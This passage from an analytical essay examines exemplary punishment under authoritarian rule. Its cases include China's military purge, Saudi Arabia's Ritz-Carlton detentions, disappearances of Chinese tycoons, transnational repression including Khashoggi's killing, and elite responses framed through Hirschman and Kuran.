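But Jones and colleagues also think that losing so many operational commanders would probably hurt the army in combat, and they can't tell whether Xi is choosing the replacements for skill or for loyalty. Zhang Youxia was the most senior officer who had fought in a war, against Vietnam in 1979. The China analyst Ruby Osman told The Straits Times that routine operations have continued largely undisturbed, but that it is hard to imagine so much upheaval causing no problems in something as complex as an invasion of Taiwan. China has continued its weapons tests and held increasingly complicated exercises, which fits her view of routine operations but can't confirm her view of an invasion.

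The purge could also make the remaining officers more cautious. Byng's court-martial condemned him for not doing his utmost in battle, so other captains knew they had to fight harder. The published findings against Zhang and Liu are mostly about money and loyalty, which gives commanders no similar reason to be bold. Commanders might refer more decisions to their superiors, or avoid the informal contacts with other services that joint operations need, in case an investigator later calls those contacts a clique. Nobody has measured this in the Chinese army, but the land officials who stopped proposing projects faced a similar choice.

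Osman thinks Xi accepts disruption now in return for discipline and readiness later. The security scholar James Char does not expect Xi to fill the empty seats before the party congress in late 2027.

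## Detaining tycoons without trial: the Saudi Ritz-Carlton and China

In November 2017 the Saudi government locked up much of the country's elite, then let most of those it accused buy their freedom. It never officially announced their names or the evidence against them, as Fortune (2018) noted when the detentions were ending. The Chinese Communist Party, by contrast, publishes a short list of a general's offences when it expels him.

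### Inside the hotel

Mohammed bin Salman had become crown prince that June, after his father, King Salman, dismissed the previous heir, Mohammed bin Nayef. On 4 November the king created an anti-corruption committee and made the crown prince its chairman. Within hours security forces had arrested eleven princes, four ministers and dozens of other officials and businessmen, according to *Silencing Dissent in Saudi Arabia* (Al-Dosari, 2017). They shut Riyadh's private airport so nobody could escape by jet, and held many of the detainees in the city's Ritz-Carlton hotel.

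The detainees included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the richest Saudi, and Bakr bin Laden, chairman of the construction giant Saudi Binladin Group. The government also held the economy minister, Adel Fakeih; a former finance minister, Ibrahim al-Assaf; and Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, whom the king had just removed as head of the National Guard. Journalists soon reported these names, so other rich Saudis knew who was in the hotel, though the government had not told them why.

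Human Rights Watch's *The Man Who Bought The World* describes the bargaining, drawing partly on a source close to six detainees. Officials apparently did not know beforehand what the detainees owned, or which assets came from corruption. They asked detainees to list their assets and then negotiated, sometimes starting from a wildly inflated estimate of someone's wealth. They froze bank accounts and barred relatives from leaving the country. The Financial Times reported that officials demanded up to 70% of some detainees' wealth.

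Human Rights Watch (2018) cites a New York Times investigation that found that 17 detainees needed hospital treatment for physical abuse and that one, Major General Ali al-Qahtani, died in custody. Someone who saw his body described a twisted neck and burns that appeared to come from electric shocks. The Saudi government called the accusations of abuse "absolutely untrue".

Miteb went free within weeks, after agreeing to pay more than $1 billion, a Saudi official said at the time. Alwaleed left in January 2018 after reaching what he called "a confirmed understanding between me and the government", according to Reuters' *Saudi winds down 15-month anti-corruption campaign* (2019). Neither side published the terms.

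The campaign officially ended in January 2019. According to the Royal Embassy of Saudi Arabia's *A Statement by the Royal Court* (2019), the committee had summoned 381 people, of whom 87 confessed and settled. Prosecutors refused to settle with 56 others because of existing criminal charges against them, and eight people turned down a settlement. Al Arabiya's *Source* (2019) adds that the authorities found 230 people innocent, but that is just the number left after subtracting the other groups from 381. Some of the 381 were only witnesses, so the number of suspects cleared is unknown. Some detainees had by then spent about 16 months in custody without charge or trial, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

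### What a settlement proves

The crown prince told an interviewer in November 2017 that 95% of the detainees had agreed to hand over cash or shares, 1% had proved their innocence and about 4% wanted to go to court, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *95% of those Arrested on Corruption Charges Agreed to Return Funds*. These agreements are not strong evidence of guilt, because the detainees could not rely on a fair trial.

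Suppose two men, one guilty of corruption and one innocent, are each worth $10 billion and would lose all of it if convicted. A fair court would convict the guilty man 80% of the time and the innocent man 10% of the time. If they care only about their expected wealth, the guilty man would pay up to $8 billion to avoid a trial and the innocent man up to $1 billion. Without a fair court, if both think refusing to pay carries an 80% risk of losing everything, both would pay up to $8 billion. The Ritz settlements are therefore weak evidence of who was corrupt, and businessmen outside the hotel had little reason to think clean accounts would protect them.

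### Counting the hundred billion

In November 2017 the attorney general said that corrupt people had misused at least $100 billion over several decades. At the end of January 2018 he announced that the government had seized assets worth over 400 billion riyals, or about $106 billion. If both figures were right, the government had recovered slightly more than his minimum estimate of the misused money in less than three months.

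Days before that announcement, the finance minister declined to confirm the $100 billion figure and said the state was unlikely to recover cash, according to Arab News' *Billions recovered in anti-graft drive, reveals Saudi finance minister* (2018). Cash settlements brought in 50 billion riyals ($13.3 billion) during 2018, an eighth of the announced total, and the minister expected nearly as much in 2019. The state had also taken about a third of Saudi Binladin Group, according to Rashad and Kalin's *Saudi corruption settlements will net "not significantly less" than $13 billion* (2018). In November 2020 the crown prince said the state had recovered 247 billion riyals ($65.9 billion) over the previous three years, plus property and shares worth "tens of billions" that it had yet to sell (Gulf Today, 2020). The unsold assets would have to be worth more than 150 billion riyals for the total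 to reach 400 billion.

The gap may have an innocent explanation, since private companies and land are hard to value and their owners may have been paying in instalments. But almost all of these figures come from the government, and outsiders can check only fragments. Human Rights Watch examined the bank statements of one detainee, a former deputy minister, and found that more than $240 million had gone to the finance ministry during his detention or shortly afterwards.

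The announced figure averages about $1.2 billion for each of the 87 people who settled. As a warning, it may have mattered more than the true figure, because an inflated total would frighten other rich families as much as an accurate one if they believed it.

### Soldiers, broadcasters and front companies

Miteb's National Guard was an armed force of tribal recruits that his father, the late King Abdullah, had overseen for decades, according to The Conversation. Mohammed bin Nayef had already lost the interior ministry in June, so after Miteb's removal no other branch of the family led a big armed force.

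The detainees also included the owners of the largest media companies in the Arab world. Alwaleed owned most of the Rotana television group, Saleh Kamel had founded the network ART, and Waleed al-Ibrahim had founded MBC, which also owned the news channel Al Arabiya. The research institute AGSI thinks observers have underestimated the importance of these three arrests. The crown prince had tried to buy MBC in 2015. ABA Journal's *Ritz-Carlton detainees were pressured to give assets to Saudis* reports that a London law firm and a large accounting firm helped transfer MBC's ownership after al-Ibrahim's detention. The media scholar Marwan Kraidy wrote in Good Authority that month that Saudi rulers had traditionally influenced the media through friendly businessmen, and he saw the arrests as part of a move to direct control.

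Some of the seized wealth had belonged to the security network of Mohammed bin Nayef, a rival of the crown prince. In December 2017 a minister, Mohammed Al Sheikh, ordered the transfer of 20 companies to the Public Investment Fund, the state fund that the crown prince chairs. Human Rights Watch, which examined Al Sheikh's letters, found that most or all of the companies were fronts that bin Nayef had set up for counterterrorism work.

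A purge of rivals does not explain every arrest. Fakeih, for example, was closely associated with the crown prince's own economic reforms, according to the Washington Institute. The institute also points out that corruption is hard to define in a country where royals have used their positions to help businesses for decades.

The crown prince defended the campaign as "shock therapy" for a corrupt economy, and his government has continued to investigate corruption since. *Saudi Arabia ramps up anti-corruption drive* (Martin, 2026) reports that the anti-corruption agency opened more than 4,800 investigations in 2025, the most on record. Every month the agency sends a text message to phones across the country with the number of arrests and the institutions under investigation, a direct attempt at general deterrence. Martin argues that the officials arrested today pose no political threat, so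 the government probably does want less corruption. Some of their colleagues are now afraid to approve large contracts, like the Chinese officials who stopped proposing land for development.

### Which shares recovered

The arrests hurt shares in some companies but not the Saudi market as a whole. The market dipped on the first trading day afterwards but closed higher because some investors expected the purge to speed up reforms, Torchia reported in *Saudi purge worries investors but may speed reforms*. Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding fell by almost 8% that day and nearly 5% the next. Shares in Al Tayyar Travel dropped 10% after the company quoted reports that one of its board members was in custody, according to Dawn's *Saudi stocks hit by political purge; Gulf feels the chill* (2017).

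Alqarni (2024), in *The Value and Cost of Political Connections for Firms in Saudi Arabia*, studied the abnormal returns of politically connected firms. Their shares did badly before the arrests. Alqarni attributes this to rumours, although other bad news for such firms in those weeks would have had the same effect. The shares did not move significantly on the day of the arrests. Afterwards, shares in firms directly involved in the purge fell sharply, while shares in other firms rose.

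During the Yukos affair, by contrast, the less transparent private companies suffered along with Yukos. One possible reason for the difference is that Saudi investors could soon see who was being held in the hotel, whereas Russian investors didn't know who would be arrested after Khodorkovsky. Investors may also have expected the other Saudi firms to take business from the detainees. In China, *The price of official-business collusion* (2019) finds that the campaign against "tigers" caused significant short-term losses for shareholders on the main stock market.

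### Chinese business figures, one at a time

China has never filled a hotel with billionaires. Its business figures have got into trouble separately, and commentators often describe all of them as having "disappeared", although their cases differ a great deal:

| Person | Regulatory action | Disappearance or detention | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao Jianhua, financier | Regulators took over nine linked financial firms in 2020 | From January 2017 | 13 years, 2022 |
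| Ren Zhiqiang, retired head of a state property company | None known | From March 2020 | 18 years, 2020 |
| Sun Dawu, owner of a farming company | Local officials took over his company in 2020 | From November 2020 | 18 years, 2021 |
| Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba | Halted share listing in 2020, later fines for his companies | Out of public view for about three months, no known detention | None |
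| Bao Fan, investment banker | None known | February 2023 to about August 2025 | None announced |

Regulators can make a rule fairly clear by punishing a company for breaking it. In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. Other internet companies could read the decision and drop the same practice.

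When a court convicts someone, the audience learns the charge and the penalty but may draw a different lesson from the one in the judgment. Ren vanished shortly after he wrote an essay about the government's handling of Covid-19. The essay described an unnamed leader, evidently Xi Jinping, as a naked clown who still wanted to be emperor. Six months after Ren vanished, a court convicted him of corruption. Sun had praised human rights lawyers and was in a land dispute with a state farm. His offences included "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge that Chinese police often use against critics. Most business owners would have concluded from these cases that keeping their accounts in order was not enough to protect them.

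The public learns least when a tycoon simply disappears. Xiao, who reportedly managed investments for the families of senior politicians, was taken from a Hong Kong hotel by unidentified men in 2017. The public heard no formal charges until his trial more than five years later. Bao's bank announced in February 2023 that it could not reach him, and then that he was cooperating with an investigation, but it did not say what the investigation was about.

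Suppose other bankers think Bao's disappearance has three equally likely explanations: he paid bribes, he had the wrong client, or investigators wanted him as a witness against a colleague. A banker who gives up bribery removes only one of these three risks. Some bankers may respond by avoiding anything that could look suspicious, like the journalists in Stern and Hassid's study. Others may decide they can't do much to protect themselves.

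In 2024 and 2025 many more executives went into liuzhi custody. Investors in listed companies often learned of a detention from a short stock exchange notice. Wang Linpeng, the chairman of the furniture retailer Easyhome, died in July 2025, four days after his company announced his release. Police from indebted local governments also travelled to other provinces to detain business owners and seize their money, a practice that Chinese critics call "distant-water fishing". It resembles the bargaining at the Ritz on a smaller scale, but it has little to do with exemplary punishment, because the police want the money and business owners cannot avoid them by behaving differently. The central government has criticised the practice, which drives away investment.

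### Jack Ma's speech

On 24 October 2020, Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that excessive regulation was stifling innovation. He controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay and was about to raise around $34 billion in the largest share listing in history. On 2 November regulators summoned him and two Ant executives for questioning. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

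The regulators had reason to worry about Ant. It arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks carried nearly all the risk. The regulators published draft rules on such lending on 2 November, and probably could not have written them in the nine days since the speech. But they had let the listing get as far as taking investors' orders. The speech therefore seems to explain the timing better than it explains the policy.

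Ma reappeared in January 2021 in a short video message to rural teachers. He later spent long periods abroad, and gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Prosecutors never charged him, but he had lost Ant and much of his influence, and other entrepreneurs could see that this had begun within days of his criticising regulators in public.

### All at once or one by one

Al Sheikh, who helped to run the Saudi settlements, told an American television interviewer in 2018 that the authorities detained everyone together because some of the money might have left the country if they had dealt with people one at a time. Mass arrests also gave the detainees no time to organise against the crown prince.

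After the arrests, other elites could see that wealth and royal blood no longer protected anyone from Mohammed bin Salman, but not which business practices he would tolerate. The way to stay safe was apparently to accept his authority and, if arrested, to pay. The government gave people some reason to believe this by releasing those who paid and then declaring the campaign over. But those it released have not always stayed safe. The former deputy minister whose bank statements Human Rights Watch examined went free in January 2018 and disappeared again in May 2022.

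The Chinese method lets magnates believe that each victim did something unusual, so they have less reason to unite. It also lets the government adjust the penalty, from a halted stock listing to 18 years in prison. The drawback is that the campaign never officially ends, so magnates cannot tell whether the next detention will be the last, whereas Saudi magnates whom the police had left alone could relax a little in 2019.

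Business owners in China can still learn from the better-known cases not to criticise Xi or his officials in public, but this rough rule does not help them much with less political cases, such as Bao's.

### When an example returns to favour

On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, and state television showed Ma sitting in the front row and shaking Xi's hand. Saudi Arabia had rehabilitated one of its detainees much sooner. Al-Assaf, the former finance minister held at the Ritz, became foreign minister in December 2018, about thirteen months after his arrest.

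Forgiving a punished tycoon can weaken the deterrent by making the penalty look temporary. Suppose a tycoon would gain 10 from criticising the government and expects a 25% chance of punishment. If punishment means permanent ruin, which he values as a loss of 50, his expected loss is 12.5 and he keeps quiet. If he expects to return to favour after a few years and values the loss at only 30, his expected loss is 7.5 and he speaks out.

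But rehabilitation can also make obedience look safer. By 2022 many Chinese entrepreneurs feared that the state had turned against private business as such, so keeping quiet would not protect them. Ma's return suggested that keeping quiet would protect them after all. The prospect of rehabilitation also gives people who have already been punished a reason not to become open opponents. Khodorkovsky's pardon, by contrast, freed him but did not restore his company or his place in Russia, and from abroad he became one of Putin's best-known critics.

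Ma returned without his old control of Ant and has not publicly repeated his attack on the regulators, so most onlookers probably did not conclude that he had got away with it. But Xi welcomed him back when the economy was weak and China needed its technology companies to compete with American ones. A magnate who noticed the timing might decide that the best way to avoid being made an example is to run a business the state can't do without.

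## Punishing critics abroad

A tycoon who flees usually leaves behind a company that the state can seize. An exiled journalist may have nothing left at home to confiscate, and the police where she now lives won't arrest her for what she writes. Suppose she values criticising the government at 10 and would lose 50 by going to prison. At home, a 60% chance of arrest makes her expected loss 30, which is more than enough to keep her quiet. If the chance abroad is 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.5, so she speaks.

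The government could silence her again by raising her risk above 20%, but that is hard to do in a foreign city. Threatening someone it can still reach, such as her brother, might work better. If she counts his imprisonment as a loss of 30, a 50% chance that the police will jail him outweighs what she gains by speaking. Both approaches are forms of transnational repression, which means a state's acts against its critics abroad.

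### How governments reach exiles

Killing is the best-known method of punishing critics abroad. A Soviet agent murdered Leon Trotsky in Mexico City in 1940, and Russian agents later poisoned the former intelligence officers Alexander Litvinenko and Sergei Skripal in England.

Abduction gives the government a living prisoner to put on trial. The Ugandan opposition leader Kizza Besigye disappeared in November 2024 while in Nairobi for a book launch, then faced treason charges in Uganda. Kenya at first denied involvement, but six months later its foreign minister admitted that Kenyan officers had helped, as Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026) report in *Collaboration and Resistance*.

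It is often easier to get the host country to send someone back. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China, although other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said the deportation avoided "retaliation from China".

A government can also ask the police organisation Interpol to circulate a red notice, a request to police elsewhere to find and arrest someone. Interpol's constitution forbids political cases, but Interpol generally presumes that a government's accusations are reasonable, and its task force has 45 people to check more than 10,000 red notices a year. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova over a red notice in 2022, and Polish border guards detained her over the same notice in September 2025. Interpol did not cancel it until February 2026. Even a notice that never leads to extradition can make an exile afraid to travel.

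Other methods isolate exiles or wear them down. Governments infect exiles' phones with spyware and organise online abuse against them, and diplomats pressure anyone who gives them a platform. In August 2026 the Buenos Aires city legislature cancelled the venue for a human rights conference after the Chinese ambassador complained about its Uyghur speakers (Pousadela 2026, *Transnational Repression*), but the conference went ahead.

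### What the counts leave out

Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan of Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy, recorded 126 incidents in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments were responsible, including six added in 2025: Afghanistan, Benin, Georgia, Kenya, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. China was the worst offender that year, followed by Vietnam and Russia, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126 incidents.

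The database covers only direct physical acts, so it leaves out spyware, online abuse and threats to relatives at home, which are probably far more common. It also omits deportees whose fate the researchers could not establish, such as dozens of asylum seekers whom the United States flew to Iran. Only 11 of the incidents in 2025 involved Interpol. The law firm GYH (2026), which has a professional interest in the subject, considers this a tiny share of the real number.

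The count also cannot measure deterrence, because a government that has frightened all its exiles into silence might not appear in it. Many of the recorded victims were not prominent critics. The 40 Uyghurs, for example, had spent over a decade in Thai detention. Their deportation would have taught other Uyghurs that they might be sent back even after escaping, but not that keeping quiet would protect them.

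### The killing of Jamal Khashoggi

Jamal Khashoggi edited a Saudi newspaper and was close to the royal court for years. After the authorities banned him from writing, he moved to the United States in 2017 and became a columnist for the *Washington Post*. He criticised the policies of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman but never publicly called for his removal.

Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, reconstructed Jamal Khashoggi's death in the UN Human Rights Council's *Annex to the Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2019), partly from recordings that Turkish intelligence had obtained from inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Khashoggi went to the consulate on 28 September 2018 for a document he needed to marry his Turkish fiancée, Hatice Cengiz. The staff treated him well and told him to come back on 2 October. By then a team of 15 Saudis had flown in, including a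 forensic doctor and a man who was to impersonate Khashoggi.

Khashoggi entered at 1.15 p.m. while Cengiz waited outside. Minutes earlier, the doctor had been discussing how to cut up a body. Officials told Khashoggi that they were taking him back to Saudi Arabia and ordered him to send his son a message, but he refused. Intelligence officers who studied the recordings think the men may have sedated him, then suffocated him with a plastic bag. The men dismembered his body, and nobody has found the remains. The impersonator left by the back door in what appeared to be Khashoggi's clothes.

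The Saudi account changed repeatedly over the next six weeks:

| Date in 2018 | Saudi account |
|---|---|
| 3 October | Khashoggi left the consulate soon after he arrived |
| 19 October | He died in a fistfight inside |
| 21 October | Agents killed him in a "rogue operation" |
| 25 October | The killing was premeditated |
| 15 November | A senior intelligence official ordered his return, by force if necessary, and the head of the negotiating team decided to kill him if talks failed |

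Callamard held the Saudi state responsible. She thought the team had planned the murder in advance, either as its main aim or in case a kidnapping failed. Her reason was that a kidnapping would not have required the doctor or the impersonator. She also found credible evidence that justified investigating the crown prince, but did not conclude that he had ordered the killing.

American intelligence analysts concluded in *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi* (2021) that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to "capture or kill" Khashoggi. In the published assessment, they inferred this from his absolute control of the security services, the involvement of a close adviser, and the fact that seven of the 15 men belonged to a guard unit that answered only to him. The analysts did not know how far in advance officials had decided to harm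 Khashoggi, so their assessment leaves open whether the prince approved a murder or a kidnapping. He denies ordering the killing but has accepted responsibility because it happened "under my watch", according to The Independent.

A Saudi court tried 11 people behind closed doors. In December 2019 it sentenced five to death and three to prison, and acquitted the rest. Khashoggi's sons then forgave the killers, and in September 2020 the court replaced the death sentences with 20-year terms. The adviser, Saud al-Qahtani, never stood trial.

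After the killing, the United States, Canada, France and Germany imposed sanctions or travel bans on the suspects, and Germany suspended arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Joe Biden promised as a candidate to make the kingdom a pariah, but he visited it in July 2022. By then a Turkish court had transferred its case to Saudi Arabia, and later that year the Biden administration decided that the crown prince, who had also become prime minister, had immunity from a lawsuit over the killing, according to DFRLab's *Pro-Saudi X accounts repeatedly harassed activist and fiancée of murdered journalist* (2023). In November 2025 Donald Trump received the crown prince at the White House and said he had known nothing about the killing. Another ruler could reasonably conclude that anger at an important country over such a killing can fade within a few years.

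### Was it meant as a warning?

Khashoggi's killing seems to have been meant mainly to silence him rather than to deter others. A warning works only if people know about it, but the Saudi team tried hard to hide what it had done. An impersonator was supposed to make it look as if Khashoggi had walked out alive, and a later team apparently cleaned the building before Turkish investigators could search it. American analysts also judged that the crown prince saw Khashoggi as a threat to the kingdom.

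A warning may still have been part of the plan. If the deception had worked, other exiles would have known that a famous critic had vanished after visiting a Saudi consulate, but foreign governments would have lacked proof. Officials may have wanted both results, but there is no direct evidence of this. The killing became a worldwide warning mostly because of Turkish leaks.

Dawn's *Saudi dissidents fear ‘long arm’ of state after Khashoggi’s murder* (2018) reports that the killing frightened many Saudi exiles, and that exiles in three countries described what they believed were attempts to lure them into Saudi embassies. Online abuse had become intense by the time the activist Manal al-Sharif deleted her Twitter account on stage at a conference, though she blamed the way others were using the platform against activists. Jadaliyya's *Here’s How Saudi Silences Those Who Discuss the Khashoggi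 Affair Online* describes other critics leaving Twitter out of fear or frustration.

Others became bolder. Mohamed Soltan, an Egyptian-American friend of Khashoggi, told Time that the attention to the case had given Arab dissidents courage. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi activist in Canada, called the crown prince a killer on Twitter and YouTube, although the police had arrested two of his brothers that August. In September 2020 he and other exiles founded an opposition party. But The Wire points out that Abdulaziz is an exception and that most Saudi opponents keep a low profile or use pseudonyms.

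These accounts probably overstate defiance, because people who had gone silent were less likely to talk to journalists. They fit the idea that exemplary punishment has little effect on committed dissidents and more on their sympathisers, but nobody seems to have measured how much Saudi exiles as a group spoke out before and after the killing.

### Punishing the family instead

Abdulaziz's brothers were victims of what *Going after the family* (Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy, 2022) calls proxy punishment. The police arrest or threaten an exile's relatives, take away their jobs or passports, or make them denounce the exile on television. This is cheaper than sending agents abroad and less likely to bring sanctions, because it happens on the state's own territory. In 2017, 85 journalists at the BBC's Persian service, more than half its staff, said Iranian authorities had interrogated their relatives.

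Moss and colleagues drew on 246 interviews with activists from Syria, Iran, Egypt and Libya. Those who were not strongly committed to politics and had few allies in their new country went silent. Those with strong commitment and strong allies, such as a large media employer or friends in parliament, fought back in public. Most were committed but lacked that support, so they worked anonymously, cut off contact with their families, or pretended to have done so. One Iranian editor shouted at his father on the phone so that the agents listening in would think the father had no influence over him.

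A threat to an exile's relatives works only if the exile cares about them and the government knows it. The threat also fails if the exile thinks obedience won't protect them. Egyptian police jailed the brothers of Abdullah el-Sherif, a popular satirist on YouTube, and his parents begged him to stop. He carried on because he didn't trust the government to leave his family alone if he gave in.

The sample consists of people who were active at some point, including some who spoke up only when the Arab uprisings began in 2011. It leaves out people who have always kept quiet, so the study probably underestimates how often proxy punishment succeeds. Proxy punishment also reaches well beyond activists. Amnesty International interviewed 32 Chinese and Hong Kong students in Europe and North America for a 2024 report, and almost a third said that officials had harassed their families.

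### Bounties and a shooting in Canada

The Hong Kong police threaten exiles openly. In July 2023 they offered HK$1 million (about $128,000) each for information leading to the arrest of eight activists accused of national security crimes, and by the end of July 2025 they had put bounties on 34 people. The city's leader, John Lee, said the authorities would pursue the first eight for life. Western police are unlikely to hand anyone over, so the bounties probably do more to isolate the activists than to catch them. In 2025 prosecutors charged the father of Anna Kwok, a wanted activist in Washington, with trying to handle her assets after he sought to cash in an insurance policy. The case showed others in Hong Kong that staying in touch with an exile could be dangerous.

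In June 2023, gunmen killed Hardeep Singh Nijjar, a Canadian who campaigned for an independent Sikh state in India, outside his temple in British Columbia. Nobody has claimed responsibility. That September, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau cited "credible allegations" of a link to Indian government agents. India called the accusation absurd and accused Canada of sheltering extremists. In 2024, Canadian police charged four Indian citizens with the murder, and each country expelled six of the other's diplomats. The killing did not stop Nijjar's most committed fellow campaigners, who have since held more unofficial referendums on independence in Canada.

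American prosecutors accused an Indian official of directing a similar plot against one of Nijjar's associates in New York. India responded very differently than it had to Canada, setting up an inquiry that in January 2025 recommended legal action against an unnamed individual. The Americans had published more evidence, but India also needed the United States more than it needed Canada.

### What host countries can change

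Host governments have the most influence over deportations, which can't happen without them. After Thailand returned the Uyghurs to China, the United States imposed visa restrictions on the Thai officials responsible. In November 2025 Thailand deported another activist, Y Quynh Bdap, to Vietnam. His deportation is a weak test of whether such penalties work, because the American policy covers returns to China, but Thai officials clearly did not expect a severe penalty for helping Vietnam.

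Police can also stop attacks. In October 2025 French officers moved a Russian campaigner between safe houses until they arrested the people suspected of plotting to kill him. Few exiles get that much protection. Arresting hired attackers may not deter the officials who hired them. An American court sentenced two men to 25 years each for a plot to murder an Iranian activist, but the Iranian officials behind it remained beyond the reach of American courts.

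Lawmakers are paying more attention to transnational repression. In June 2026 the European Parliament passed its second motion on the subject in a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *European Parliament Presses for Action to End Transnational Repression* (2026). *State-Level Legislation on Transnational Repression in the United States* (Vaughan, Bromund and Rawls, 2026) describes growing activity in state legislatures. But immigration officials can undo this work. In 2025 the United States deported an exiled Russian dissident and an army deserter to Russia, where police promptly arrested both.

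Threats to relatives are the hardest problem for a host country, because its police have no power where the relatives live. Publicity sometimes helps. An Egyptian activist in Germany threatened to tell members of parliament and journalists what was happening to his family, and the pressure on them eased for a while. It increased again after he took part in public events and met European officials.

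## How elites respond: loyalty, silence and exit

Members of an elite who see a ruler punish one of their own can keep quiet, make a show of loyalty, move their money and families abroad, or join with others to resist. Most neither flee nor protest. The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a company or a state can leave it (exit) or complain (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes them put off leaving and try complaining first.

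Exemplary punishment makes speaking out more dangerous, so it should push people towards silence or exit. How easily they can leave depends on what they own. A software founder can live in Singapore and hold shares through an offshore company, but the owner of a nickel mine can't move the mine. The mine owner can still send dividends to a foreign bank and children to a foreign school, in case obedience doesn't protect them at home. Rulers sometimes want critics to leave. Hirschman observed that Latin American governments had long encouraged their critics to go into exile, because critics who leave stop making trouble at home.

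Elites can show preemptive loyalty without feeling any attachment to the ruler, and they are likely to do so once silence starts to look like disagreement. If ten magnates all stay silent about a new policy, nobody learns anything from their silence, but if nine of them praise it, the tenth stands out. Each wants to seem slightly more enthusiastic than the least enthusiastic of the others, much as the players in Andreoni and Gee's experiment wanted to give slightly more than the lowest giver. The praise and payments can therefore grow well beyond what the ruler asked for.

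### Why nobody knows how many disagree

To resist together, people have to know that others would join them. The economist Timur Kuran explains in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) why they often don't know this. When social pressure leads people to misrepresent what they want, he calls it "preference falsification." If everyone does it, each person sees only the others' apparent support and may feel alone in disagreeing.

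In Kuran's argument, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak out first. Ten magnates might all privately oppose the ruler. One will speak out whatever happens, two will speak once at least two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. The first speaks and nobody follows, so the ruler appears to have 90% support. But if one of the two magnates who were waiting for two speakers becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that magnate also speaks, which brings in a third, and so on until all ten are in opposition. Nobody could have predicted this from the magnates' public statements, which were the same in both cases until the second one spoke.

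Punishing the first person to speak out makes others wait for more people to do so before they join in. Magnates are few enough to ask one another's views in private, but anyone they approach could win favour by reporting the conversation.

### Money leaving Russia and Saudi Arabia

Exit is easier to measure than opinion, because some of it appears in the balance of payments. Russia's central bank estimated how much private capital left the country on balance each year:

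| Year | Net private capital flow | Average price of Russian oil |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About $15 billion out | $23 a barrel |
| 2002 | About $8 billion out | $24 |
| 2003 | About $2 billion out | $27 |
| 2004 | About $9 billion out | $34 |
| 2005 | Close to zero | $51 |
| 2006 | More than $40 billion in | $61 |

The outflow of capital from Russia rose by about $7 billion in 2004, the year after Khodorkovsky's arrest. The Yukos affair may have contributed, but the rise only returned the outflow to its 2002 level, and a run on several Russian banks in the summer of 2004 also scared depositors. Higher oil prices make the effect of the affair harder to isolate, because they gave exporters more dollars to keep abroad while making Russia more attractive to lenders. By 2006 large amounts of money were flowing into Russia, even though Khodorkovsky was still in prison. The removal of the last currency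 controls that July contributed to the inflow.

Net capital flow figures can also hide exit. If a magnate borrows $1 billion from a London bank for his Russian company and moves $1 billion of his own money to Switzerland, the net flow is zero, but he has much less to lose in Russia.

The political response seems clearer, though the evidence for it is mostly testimony. Aslund (2005), in *Kangaroo Court Costs*, wrote that the remaining oligarchs made more money than before but were out of politics. Davidoff (2013), in *How Khodorkovsky's Arrest Ruined Russia*, wrote that big business also avoided human rights groups and independent media, and that owners who funded the wrong politicians could expect financial audits followed by criminal charges. Both are opinion articles by critics of Putin, but they describe owners who give up politics and keep their businesses running, as a ruler would want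 from an exemplary punishment.

In Saudi Arabia, foreign direct investment fell from about $7.5 billion in 2016 to $1.4 billion in 2017, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Much of the fall came from multinationals withdrawing money, including Shell's sale of its half of a petrochemicals venture for $820 million that summer. Commentators often blamed the Ritz-Carlton arrests, but these came only in November. Investment partly recovered in 2018, despite Khashoggi's murder that October.

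JPMorgan analysts estimated that Saudi residents moved $80 billion abroad in 2017 and $65 billion in 2018, the year after the arrests. The fall could have come from fear among rich Saudis as easily as from confidence. The government had frozen accounts and stopped detainees' relatives from travelling, and people who expect the state to watch their transfers may leave their money where it is.

### Chinese technology companies after 2020

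Chinese technology companies responded to Jack Ma's troubles by pledging large sums. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, pledged 50 billion yuan ($7.7 billion) for social projects in April 2021. It pledged another 50 billion that August, about a day after Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity" and for the rich to give more back. The two pledges came to over 60% of Tencent's 2020 profit. Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan by 2025, and the online retailer Pinduoduo promised 10 billion for farming.

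The timing of Tencent's second pledge is hard to explain without politics. But Ma's fall was only one of several pressures. Regulators were also fining internet companies, blocking mergers and restricting children's video games, so Tencent might have tried to please them even if Ma had never given his speech. The pledges may also have cost less than they seemed to, because Alibaba's covered several years and included support for small businesses and rural technology, which could bring it customers.

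Several founders of Chinese technology companies gave up senior posts. Colin Huang resigned as chairman of Pinduoduo in March 2021, Zhang Yiming announced two months later that he would step down as chief executive of ByteDance, and Richard Liu handed over as chief executive of the retailer JD.com in April 2022. A less visible founder is less likely to be targeted, but Zhang said he was leaving because he was a poor manager who preferred reading and daydreaming. Jeff Bezos also stepped down as chief executive of Amazon in 2021, with no comparable threat from his government. The fact that several Chinese founders stepped down within two years suggests that politics played some part, but it doesn't show how large a part in any one case.

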